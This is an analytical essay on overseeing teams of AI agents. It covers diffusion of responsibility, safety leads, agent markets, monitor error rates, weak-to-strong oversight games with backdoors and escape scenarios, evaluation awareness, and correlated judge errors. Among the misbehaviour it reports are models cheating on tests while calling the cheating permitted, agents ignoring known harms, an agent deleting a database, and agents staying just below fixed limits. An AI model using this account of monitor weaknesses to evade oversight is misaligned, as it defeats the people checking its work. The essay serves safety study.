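For the consulting proposals, the researchers used an ethics lead that sat outside the normal chain of command but had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the ethics lead alone raised the teams' ethics scores above those of single agents, and adding a document raised them further. A language model graded the proposals, and the comparison left out runs that didn't produce one. This exclusion removed up to 124 of 150 single-agent runs for one model under prompts that put business first. If many of those runs were refusals, the comparison leaves out the single agents' most cautious behavior.

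### Testing, discovering and fixing

Srinivasan and colleagues explain much of the gap by diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Here it means that agents which would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team.

This can happen in two ways. The coders may each test their own module but never run the finished program on patient data, so nobody finds out that it misses sepsis cases. Or an agent may find out and do nothing because the fault is in someone else's module. Some agents said that another agent should fix the fault, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some signed off their work without mentioning it.

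Keeping to an assigned task is usually good behaviour. A coder that rewrote other coders' modules whenever it disagreed with them would be hard to work with and sometimes dangerous. Drexler's proposal relies on agents staying within bounded roles, and these coders mostly did so. The harm got through because nobody was responsible for the whole program.

To see how much this mattered, a language model read the transcripts of each run and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program (*T*), discovered harm to patients (*D*) or tried to fix it (*F*). It had to support each label with a quotation. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which asks how much of a difference between two groups remains after accounting for something that happened along the way. They fitted the regression

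safety score = arrangement + model + β₁*T* + β₂*D* + β₃*F*

in stages. *T*, *D* and *F* are each 1 if the behaviour occurred in a run and 0 if it didn't.

Before adjusting for *T*, *D* and *F*, single agents had an advantage of 24.1 points over ordinary teams, averaged across the models. Adjusting for testing reduced this to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts at a fix reduced it to 3.9. So the three behaviours account for 84% of the single agents' advantage. They also account for 76% of the safety lead's advantage over the ordinary team, but only 6% of the document's. The document seems instead to make coders more cautious within their own modules, which may be why it still helps when a team has a lead.

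Other things equal, attempting a fix was associated with a score 35.8 points higher, and discovering harm with a score 17.6 points lower. Discovering a problem doesn't solve it, and agents can only discover harm in a program that has something wrong with it, so the negative figure isn't surprising.

Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so they can say that being in a team lowered the scores. They didn't assign the testing or fixing, so, as they point out, the 84% is not a causal estimate, and more testing and fixing might not close 84% of the gap. Perhaps a greater sense of responsibility led single agents both to test more and to choose more cautious settings from the start. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels despite the quotations.

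The figure also applies only to the sepsis task. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the single agent's advantage, which wasn't statistically significant. Teams discovered harm in about 7% of ordinary runs on the news task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Something else must explain most of the gap on the news task, and one possible explanation is the incomplete tickets that Shen and colleagues found.

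### Another copy of the same model

The safety lead was one of the eight coders and ran on the same model as the rest of the team. It had no extra training in ethics. The manager gave it a different job and let it see the whole program and change any part of it.

Being able to see and change the whole program may not be enough unless one agent is clearly in charge. Teams did not reliably improve when every coder was responsible for the whole program and free to fix any module, although each coder had nearly the same permissions as a lead. The likely difference is that a lead can't leave the problem to anyone else and doesn't neglect its own work by looking at the whole program. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the lead received the responsibility, the assignment and the authority together.

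By the failure test, much of the burden has moved to the lead. If the lead neglects its job, the team is back to something like the ordinary arrangement, and the same harm can get through. If it is hostile, it can change any file in the project. It also has to be competent enough to judge the whole program, since a lead that understood only one module would have little reason to test the rest. These requirements are close to those for a single agent, except that the lead doesn't have to write everything itself.

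So the results support the view that splitting up a system moves the need for trust to one of its parts. They don't show that this part must be a specially trusted model, since an ordinary copy in the right position was often enough for these tasks.

That conclusion depends on how the copy behaves alone. Srinivasan and colleagues counted a remedy as successful if it brought teams back to the behaviour of the single agent, which they took to be aligned. If a model had a hidden aim of its own, making one copy the lead would give that aim more power. A separate monitor outside the team might avoid this, but it would need a similarly broad view. Every team in the study ran on a single model, so it remains unclear whether a weaker but more thoroughly tested lead could do the job.

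Using copies of the same model may also make diffusion of responsibility worse. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that groups of models from the same family lost much more accuracy than mixed groups when reasoning together. In some cases, changing the order in which the models appeared recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy. But that study measured reasoning accuracy, and Srinivasan and colleagues did not run a mixed team for comparison in theirs.

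### What clear responsibility costs

A theorem about collective decisions leads to a similar conclusion through different reasoning. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome.

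Suppose a reviewer and then an employee must approve deleting the company's old database. If both approve and the records are lost, either could have prevented it, so responsibility is diffuse. Naumov and Tao prove that two agents can avoid this only if one of them is a dictator, meaning that it can bring about any possible outcome alone. With more agents, the only alternative is an "elected dictatorship", in which the agents' moves eventually put one of them in sole charge of the decision.

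With two independent vetoes, both must fail before the harm can happen, but each party can also rely on the other to catch a problem. Giving the decision to a single party makes responsibility clear, but that party's failure alone can then cause the harm, which makes it a trusted part by definition.

The theorem covers only decisions that agents make one after another, with full knowledge of the earlier moves. A secret majority vote, for example, can avoid diffusion without a dictator. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't predict their results, because it concerns who is to blame and they measured whether agents act. Two vetoes may work well if both parties take them seriously, but the experiments suggest that models in a team often don't, at least without a specific assignment.

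### General ability without a manager

All these remedies require someone who can appoint a lead. *Distributional AGI Safety* considers a future in which there may be no such person, because a patchwork AGI has emerged from a network of separate agents.

The paper's example is a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and an orchestrator combines their work. But agents could find each other through directories and buy each other's services, so the network might not need an orchestrator. If the agents belong to four companies, no owner sees the whole job or has the right to change the other companies' agents.

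Companies would have good commercial reasons to build such networks. Specialised agents may be cheaper than one very capable model, and they can work well without a central coordinator. Kim and colleagues found that agents that communicated directly with each other did 9.2% better than a single agent at web browsing, although every kind of team did much worse than a single agent at tasks that required a strict sequence of steps.

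A patchwork AGI might also be hard to recognise, because there would be no single system to test. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests looking for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. A patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better way of distributing tasks.

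Responsibility could become very diffuse in such a network. Suppose a user asks an assistant, A, for a report. A hires B, and B hires C. A may have no contract with C and no way to monitor it, and B may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report on that work, while A checks whether B is good at checking. A then has to trust either B's judgement or an outside body that certifies it.

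They also propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains. At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. This resembles appointing a safety lead because it makes one party answerable for the result, but liability only gives that party a motive to prevent harm. The lead in the experiments could inspect and change every file, whereas an agent that accepts liability for C's work may still be unable to see it. A promise of compensation is also worth little if the harm is larger than anyone can pay for.

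### Trusting the market

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents trade in a controlled market, separated from the open internet and from critical infrastructure. Rules of trade are the first layer of protection, followed by safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. The main argument for this design is that people can observe and regulate transactions between agents more easily than they can understand and align the reasoning inside one large model. That seems plausible for transactions that people can read, but a record of every payment doesn't show what the agents are jointly working towards.

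Some of the market's institutions would have fairly narrow jobs. A registry, for example, would give every agent an identity that nobody can forge and link it to a legal owner. The market would have to trust the registry, because if it failed, an agent banned for fraud could come back under a new name. But the registry would need less trust than a general agent, because keeping accurate records takes much less judgement and auditors could check the work.

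Circuit breakers, modelled on those of stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading at signs of danger, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking over most of the computing power. Stopping trading is simple to automate, but someone still has to decide which signs matter and whether it is safe to start again. According to the paper, advanced agents are likely to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any fixed limit, so it recommends keeping some limits secret and changing them. The people or systems that choose these limits would therefore need good judgement and discretion.

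AI judges would make the broadest judgements. A contract written as computer code can release a payment automatically, but it can't assess whether a financial analysis is any good, so the paper proposes that an AI judge read the work and pass or fail it. An agent would also lose a deposit if an AI overseer decided it had acted maliciously or negligently. Judges in a market that handles almost any task would need to be able to evaluate all of that work. A judge that wrongly approves a dangerous piece of work could be enough to let it through, so this part of the burden has moved from the agents to the judges. The paper recommends that independent bodies supply the judges and test them strictly, which helps only if those bodies can recognise good judgement across the same range of work.

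The market would not remove the need for well-behaved agents either, since the paper's proposal requires each one to be aligned. The proposal also relies on people to verify actions that affect the outside world, though according to the paper, a capable system could manipulate them or produce more requests than they can handle. The paper's case for several layers depends on their failures being largely uncorrelated, which would be hard to achieve if the traders, judges and overseers all ran on the same few models.

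The registry, circuit breakers and courts would also need a central authority to run them. The paper warns that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them against others. For example, whoever controlled the registry could exclude a competitor's agents by revoking their identities, and whoever controlled the circuit breakers could prevent them from stopping their own agents. Spreading control more widely would make capture harder but could also make it slower to stop the market in an emergency. The paper leaves open how to hold the people and systems in charge of the market accountable.

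## The monitor: why competence and trustworthiness pull apart

A designer who doesn't trust a model enough to make it the safety lead can instead put a monitor outside the team that can stop the team's work but can't do any of it. The monitor still has to understand what the team is doing, and the models that understand most tend to have the intentions that are hardest to establish.

### What a monitor receives and returns

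A monitor may read an agent's actions, chain of thought (the reasoning text the agent writes as it works), or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the database migration, the record of actions might show a command that deletes a table, while the chain of thought shows that the agent believes the copy is finished. A monitor that sees only the actions has to work out whether the deletion is premature. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds two other possible sources, the messages between agents and a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works.

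The monitor usually returns a suspicion score. If the score passes a threshold, the system may block the action, make the agent try again or send the case to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal proposal from 2026, points out that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't by itself prevent them. The agent at PocketOS deleted everything in nine seconds, so an alarm would have helped only if the system had held the command until somebody answered.

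### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A monitor's miss rate, *m*, is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless actions it flags. If no later check exists, a miss means the harm happens. A false alarm only delays some work and takes up a person's time, but false alarms add up because there are many harmless actions.

Suppose the company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches nine of the ten harmful actions and also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Somebody then faces about 1,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than 1% are real. At five minutes each, that is 84 hours of work, enough for ten full-time employees. If *b* is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, then

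share of alarms that are real = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

The company could raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but raises the miss rate to 40%. The monitor would then raise about 106 alarms a day, which one person could just about handle, but it would miss four harmful actions a day instead of one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better monitor.

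Real base rates can be much lower. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other people's systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. In practice, an AI had to review them, and the one used came from the same family as the models under investigation.

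An earlier search missed one of the four incidents because the transcripts it covered did not include that incident. Even a monitor with a low miss rate cannot catch harm in material it never receives.

Developers can measure false alarms by checking the alarms, but to measure misses they need to know about harmful actions that the monitor overlooked. When AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its cybersecurity tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the miss rate from examples of cheating people had found by hand. It rightly reported the results as lower bounds, because such an estimate mainly covers the kinds of cheating people already recognise.

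### Trusted because it is weak

Designers often trust a monitor because it is weak. If a model is too limited to plan sabotage and hide it, they don't need to know much about its intentions, and limits are easier to test than intentions. But the same limits also make it a worse monitor. A small model can see that a script deletes a table, but it may miss that an odd date comparison in the copying script will skip every customer who joined before 2010.

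*Back to Basics* (2026) says that nearly all AI control methods use a weaker trusted monitor, so the system's safety depends on how good that monitor is. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a general review, describes such monitoring as useful but only partly effective. It adds that when the trusted model can't follow the worker's reasoning, designers use isolated copies of the untrusted model as monitors. A copy can probably understand whatever the worker understands, but every doubt about the worker also applies to the copy.

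Even so, an untrusted monitor is less dangerous than an untrusted worker, because its silence does damage only if the worker also misbehaves. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given model has a hidden hostile aim. If the worker and the monitor were independent, the chance that both had one would be 0.25%. If they are copies of one model, they probably share any such aim, and the figure is close to 5% again. (Different models can also share errors, to a lesser extent.)

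The company could instead look for strong evidence that a capable model is trustworthy and make that model the monitor. But evidence good enough for that might also be good enough to let the model do the migration. Either way, the company would rely on one general model for both intent and competence, as it would with a single agent. Using the model only as a monitor would still help, because a monitor needs no access to the databases and can't delete anything by mistake.

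Weak monitors may also be subject to the doubts about strong models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming against their developers. The review warns of a circular dependence if AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI. A monitor too weak to sabotage anything itself could still contain a flaw that a more capable model put there.

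### How narrow the job can be

A weak monitor might be competent enough if its job is narrow. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies. Some of these jobs are much narrower than others. To detect an unauthorised deletion, the monitor needs a list of commands and permissions, whereas detecting a mistake in a script requires knowing what a correct script would do.

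Every step of an unsanctioned strategy may look fine on its own. To decide whether the 2,000-step plan to cure cancer is harmful, a monitor needs much of the same knowledge as the plan-maker: what the steps would do together, how patients and regulators would react, and whether a safer route existed.

Checking is often easier than doing when someone has named the property to check. A person who couldn't write a script to copy a database can still confirm that the copy has the same number of records. "Not harmful" is harder to check because it covers every side effect that anyone might care about. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about confirming that a program does X and only X.

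*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied models that judge answers without a reference answer. It concludes that scaling or diversifying the judge doesn't restore trustworthy supervision where verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. As a remedy, it proposes that the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it is assessing. This is sensible for a mathematics problem, but a monitor that must first write its own cancer plan is doing the planner's job. The judges in that study supplied the training rewards, so the models they judged were under pressure to become convincing. A monitor would face less of this problem if its verdicts were never used in training.

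Greater capability doesn't always make a model a better monitor, and the right instruction can matter more. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models acting as safety monitors scored an average of 39.1 points below the best attainable result, although they had all the evidence they needed for a perfect score. The shortfall had no detectable relationship with the models' capability, though a sample of nine would reveal only a large effect. A 20-line program reached the best possible score, and the same models got at least 99.7% right once the researchers told them what to compare.

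A weak model can monitor well when its instructions are precise, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use weak monitors. But somebody has to know which comparison matters, so the monitor depends on that person's judgement.

The strictness of a policy matters in the same way. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 200 items as safe or unsafe. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 59% of the verdicts, always in the expected direction, while rewording the policy without changing its meaning had no measurable effect beyond ordinary noise. So the model followed the policy fairly well, and whoever wrote the policy did most of the judging. The noise was considerable, though, as the model changed 6.3% of its verdicts when it judged the same items again. That is much higher than the 1% false-alarm rate in the company's example, although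 routine actions are probably easier to classify than test items.

### Supervision across a capability gap

If a monitor's job can't be made narrow, it matters how far a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They had models of different strengths play both roles in four games:

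- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who is the Guard, decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for hidden malicious behaviour.
- In Wargames, an AI and its monitor submit moves in a story about an AI company, and a third model decides whether the AI escapes.

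They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to predict results. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A Guard 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven. Each model had one rating as a Guard, another as a Houdini, and a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted curves to see how skill at each game depends on general ability. They expected skill to stay flat until a model can play the game, then rise in a straight line, then level off when further ability makes no difference.

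In Debate and Wargames, general ability made models better Guards but hardly affected their performance as Houdinis. In Mafia, it helped both roles, but Guards more. Backdoor Code was the worrying exception, where Houdinis improved steeply with ability while Guards barely improved. The stronger models' backdoors were more likely to work, though they were no harder to spot.

From these curves, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 general points above the first Guard:

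| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Wargames | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, as in Christiano's plan, each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the first Guard is 500 general points below the final model and 300 points behind it at the game, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Supervising the final model directly works 15% of the time. The best arrangement uses one intermediate model. Each Guard is then 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, so both steps succeed only 18% of the time. With two intermediate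 models, each Guard is slightly ahead and wins 55% of the time, but all three steps succeed only 16% of the time.

I wouldn't be surprised if real figures were very different.

The Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than escaping. Engels and colleagues also say that their backdoors were often obvious to people, and that real oversight steps may affect one another, which would make simple multiplication wrong. The slopes are more useful than the percentages because they suggest that whether supervision gets easier or harder as models improve depends a lot on the task, over which designers have some choice.

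Some results from 2026 are more hopeful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds that, compared with simpler ways of judging, debate helps a weaker judge reward a stronger model's correct answers. In *Interactive Monitoring*, monitors questioned agents about their work as they did it. In all six pairings where the monitor was less capable than the agent, the agents completed fewer forbidden side tasks than when they only expected oversight. The two stronger monitors achieved larger reductions than the weakest, GPT-4.1-mini. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the capability gap, but it suggests that a monitor can partly make up for limited understanding by asking questions.

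It is also unclear whether the gap is the right thing to measure. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models in training learn to exploit weaker judges sooner, and asks whether the cause is the judge's own ability or the gap between its ability and that of the model it judges. If the cause is the judge's own ability, a developer could keep improving its monitors and worry less about how fast the workers improve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using these methods to supervise stronger models in production.

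### What monitoring depends on

Even a competent monitor needs something informative to read. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature to assess whether monitors will continue to have it. *Loss of Oversight* (AISI, May 2026) found that current oversight works largely because of features that today's models happen to have, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

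According to the report's executive summary, the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal. Monitoring actions alone provides a baseline, which is enough when a harmful action is obvious. Methods that read a model's internal activations might eventually detect what actions don't reveal. Developers have begun to use simple versions, but the more advanced ones aren't ready for safety-critical work. Future models might reason in internal states instead of text, or store memories in a form that nobody can read. The report estimates how likely such changes are only for the period before AI research is fully automated.

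The experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will become dominant, and about whether it is enough to monitor a model's actions and add safeguards such as blocking or undoing them. AISI notes that if this isn't enough, developers will need stronger evidence in advance that the model itself is aligned. They would then still have to solve the problem that monitoring was meant to avoid.

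Writing personally in May, Taylor thought people could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, for example by reading their reasoning or because the models admitted it. AISI's later study of cheating complicates this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted. A model that considers a forbidden shortcut acceptable has no reason to flag it, so the monitor has to know the rules and apply them itself.

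By December, AISI was reporting that several properties monitoring depends on had weakened, some faster than it expected. One is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The previous best was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Mills points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, developers would have to rely more on the models' good behaviour and less on their own ability to check it.

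AISI also found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though it didn't necessarily behave differently in all of them. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, the share of transcripts in which the model's internal activations connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

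The main reason to trust a strong model as a monitor is its behaviour in tests, and good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have detected the test. Weak models are less likely to detect tests, so their results are better evidence, but they are also less able to understand what they read. As models improve, the gap between their competence and how far developers can trust them may therefore widen, because test results become weaker evidence while the work being monitored becomes harder to follow.

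### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produces the model's answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that each property needs its own evidence, and they give an example of each occurring without the other.

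In the first, a fairly small model, DeepSeek-14B, analysed code for security flaws. Li and colleagues found an internal activation pattern associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote about finding flaws had some connection to how it reached its answers.

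Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, but chose the right label only 42% of the time. Labeling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models whose work they judged, they marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues made the instructions stricter, the judges accepted almost nothing, rejecting correct analyses too.

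In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The judges unanimously accepted this, but it was wrong, because the functions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same null character. The judges were almost certainly more capable than the model, so being outmatched can't explain their mistake. Two people with the same information agreed moderately well with each other, while the judges agreed only slightly with either.

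The second example used multiple-choice questions with a false statement that an expert favoured a wrong answer. GPT-5.4, as the monitor, correctly identified whether the model had changed its answer in all 22 selected cases. But it had the right answers, and a rule that looked only at the model's final answer would have done equally well. Most of the reasoning mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to find where in the model the expert's supposed opinion had its effect all failed. The monitor's accuracy therefore gave no evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

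If the company's monitor keeps approving bad scripts, asking the workers for longer or more honest explanations may not help, because the problem may be the monitor. Even if the monitor has an excellent record, the workers' explanations may be false.

Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors. But once a monitor is better than human experts, agreement with those experts can no longer show that it is reliable, and developers need another way to check it. They can test a security flaw by running the attack to see whether it works, and they can check the database migration by counting the records. The equivalent test for a ten-year drug programme is to carry out the plan, but the monitor has to give its verdict before that.

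## Several checkers at once: critics, auditors and red teams

If no single monitor is good enough, a designer can use several. The company that is moving its database could have one model review each script, another compare the whole plan with the company's contracts, and a third attack the new system to find weaknesses before any customer uses it. Each might be mediocre, but if any one can stop the work, the harm gets through only when all three miss it. By the failure test, then, none of them is a trusted part, and the company would no longer have to find one checker that is both competent and trustworthy enough.

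Safety engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains it with the well-known picture of protections as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The paper compares one protection that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single protection.

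### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful scripts. If their misses are independent, both miss the same script 1% of the time. More generally, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their miss rates and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two checkers miss exactly the same scripts. Then

share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

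With a correlation of 0.25, this gives 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09, or 3.25%. A fairly weak correlation therefore more than triples the number of harmful scripts that get through, compared with independent checkers. The second checker is still worth having, since it catches about two thirds of what the first one misses.

Adding more checkers won't help with misses that have a common cause. Suppose each checker misses 10% of harmful scripts, and a quarter of those misses have a common cause, such as a type of date error that none of the models learned to notice. Every checker then misses the same 2.5% of harmful scripts. If the remaining misses are independent, two checkers together miss 3.1%, three miss just over 2.5%, and a hundred still miss 2.5%. If all the misses were independent, three checkers together would miss 0.1%.

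Correlation matters more as checkers get better. If both checkers have miss rate *p*, the correlated part of the formula is *ρ*(1 − *p*)/*p* times the independent part. With a correlation of 0.25, that ratio is about 0.6 for checkers that miss 30% of harmful scripts and about 25 for checkers that miss 1%. Two checkers that each miss 1% would together miss one harmful script in 10,000 if they were independent, but about one in 390 with this correlation. Assuming independence is therefore riskiest for designers who need very low failure rates.

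These figures also apply only if harmful scripts turn up at random. A hostile worker that could guess which blind spots the checkers share would write only scripts that exploit them, so the average miss rate would be a poor estimate of its chance of getting a script through.

False alarms add up too. If five independent checkers each flag 1% of harmless actions, and any one of them can block an action, together they block nearly 5% of harmless actions. For the company's agents, that is about 4,900 false alarms a day, compared with 1,000 for a single checker. Many systems avoid this by letting the checkers vote, but the vote is wrong whenever most of the checkers make the same mistake.

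### How much models' mistakes overlap

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so their raw rate of agreement doesn't measure how similar their mistakes are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that accounts for this, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

Given a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to each option. If two models each picked an option at random according to these probabilities, there would be some chance that they picked the same one. Averaged over all the questions, this is their observed agreement, *c*_obs. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two independent models would show if they were as accurate as these two and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Then

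CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

For example, suppose every question has four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 80%. Independent models would agree on about 65.3% of questions, with both choosing the correct answer on 64% and the same wrong answer on 1.3%. If the real models agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28, which puts them 28% of the way from independence to complete agreement. A value of 0 means the models are as alike as their accuracy implies, and a negative value means they are less alike.

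Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. This bias makes a model less useful for reviewing the work of a similar one, because it is probably most lenient about the mistakes it would make itself. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

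*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers of more than 350 models to find out why their errors correlate. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, whose questions mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Other things equal, two models on this second leaderboard agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture.

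More accurate models' mistakes were more alike, even when the models had different developers and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying models from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

The 60% figure can't go into the formula for shared misses, because it measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong about the same question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation that the formula needs. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges, the number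 of independent judges who would supply as much information is roughly

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

which comes to 2.2 for these nine. Adding more judges of the same sort can never raise it above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so the models probably do better on clear-cut questions. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes when choosing the better of two answers.

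The judges in that study are now fairly old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers. Each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Yet the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Together, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors in a group of small open models had a correlation of only about 0.2, but those models were wrong about a third of the time. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the questions were for the small models and still found nearly the same overlap among the strong ones. They don't know what causes the overlap.

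### Better checkers or different checkers

Two models may reach the same answer in different ways, so checkers that read their internal states might make mistakes more independently than checkers that read their answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with pairs drawn from 15 open models. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. They compared the models' answers when asked whether each claim was true with the outputs of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on each model's activations to distinguish true claims from false ones. To make the comparison fair, they had the answers and the probes accept the same number of claims.

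False agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% with the probes. The formula for shared misses shows where the improvement came from:

| What the checker reads | Overlap if errors were independent | Extra overlap from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models' answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| The models' internal states | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the independent part. The probes made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were at least as correlated as the mistakes in the models' answers (0.28 against 0.25). Gorbett and colleagues also point out that the probes benefited from training on labelled examples, while the models' answers did not.

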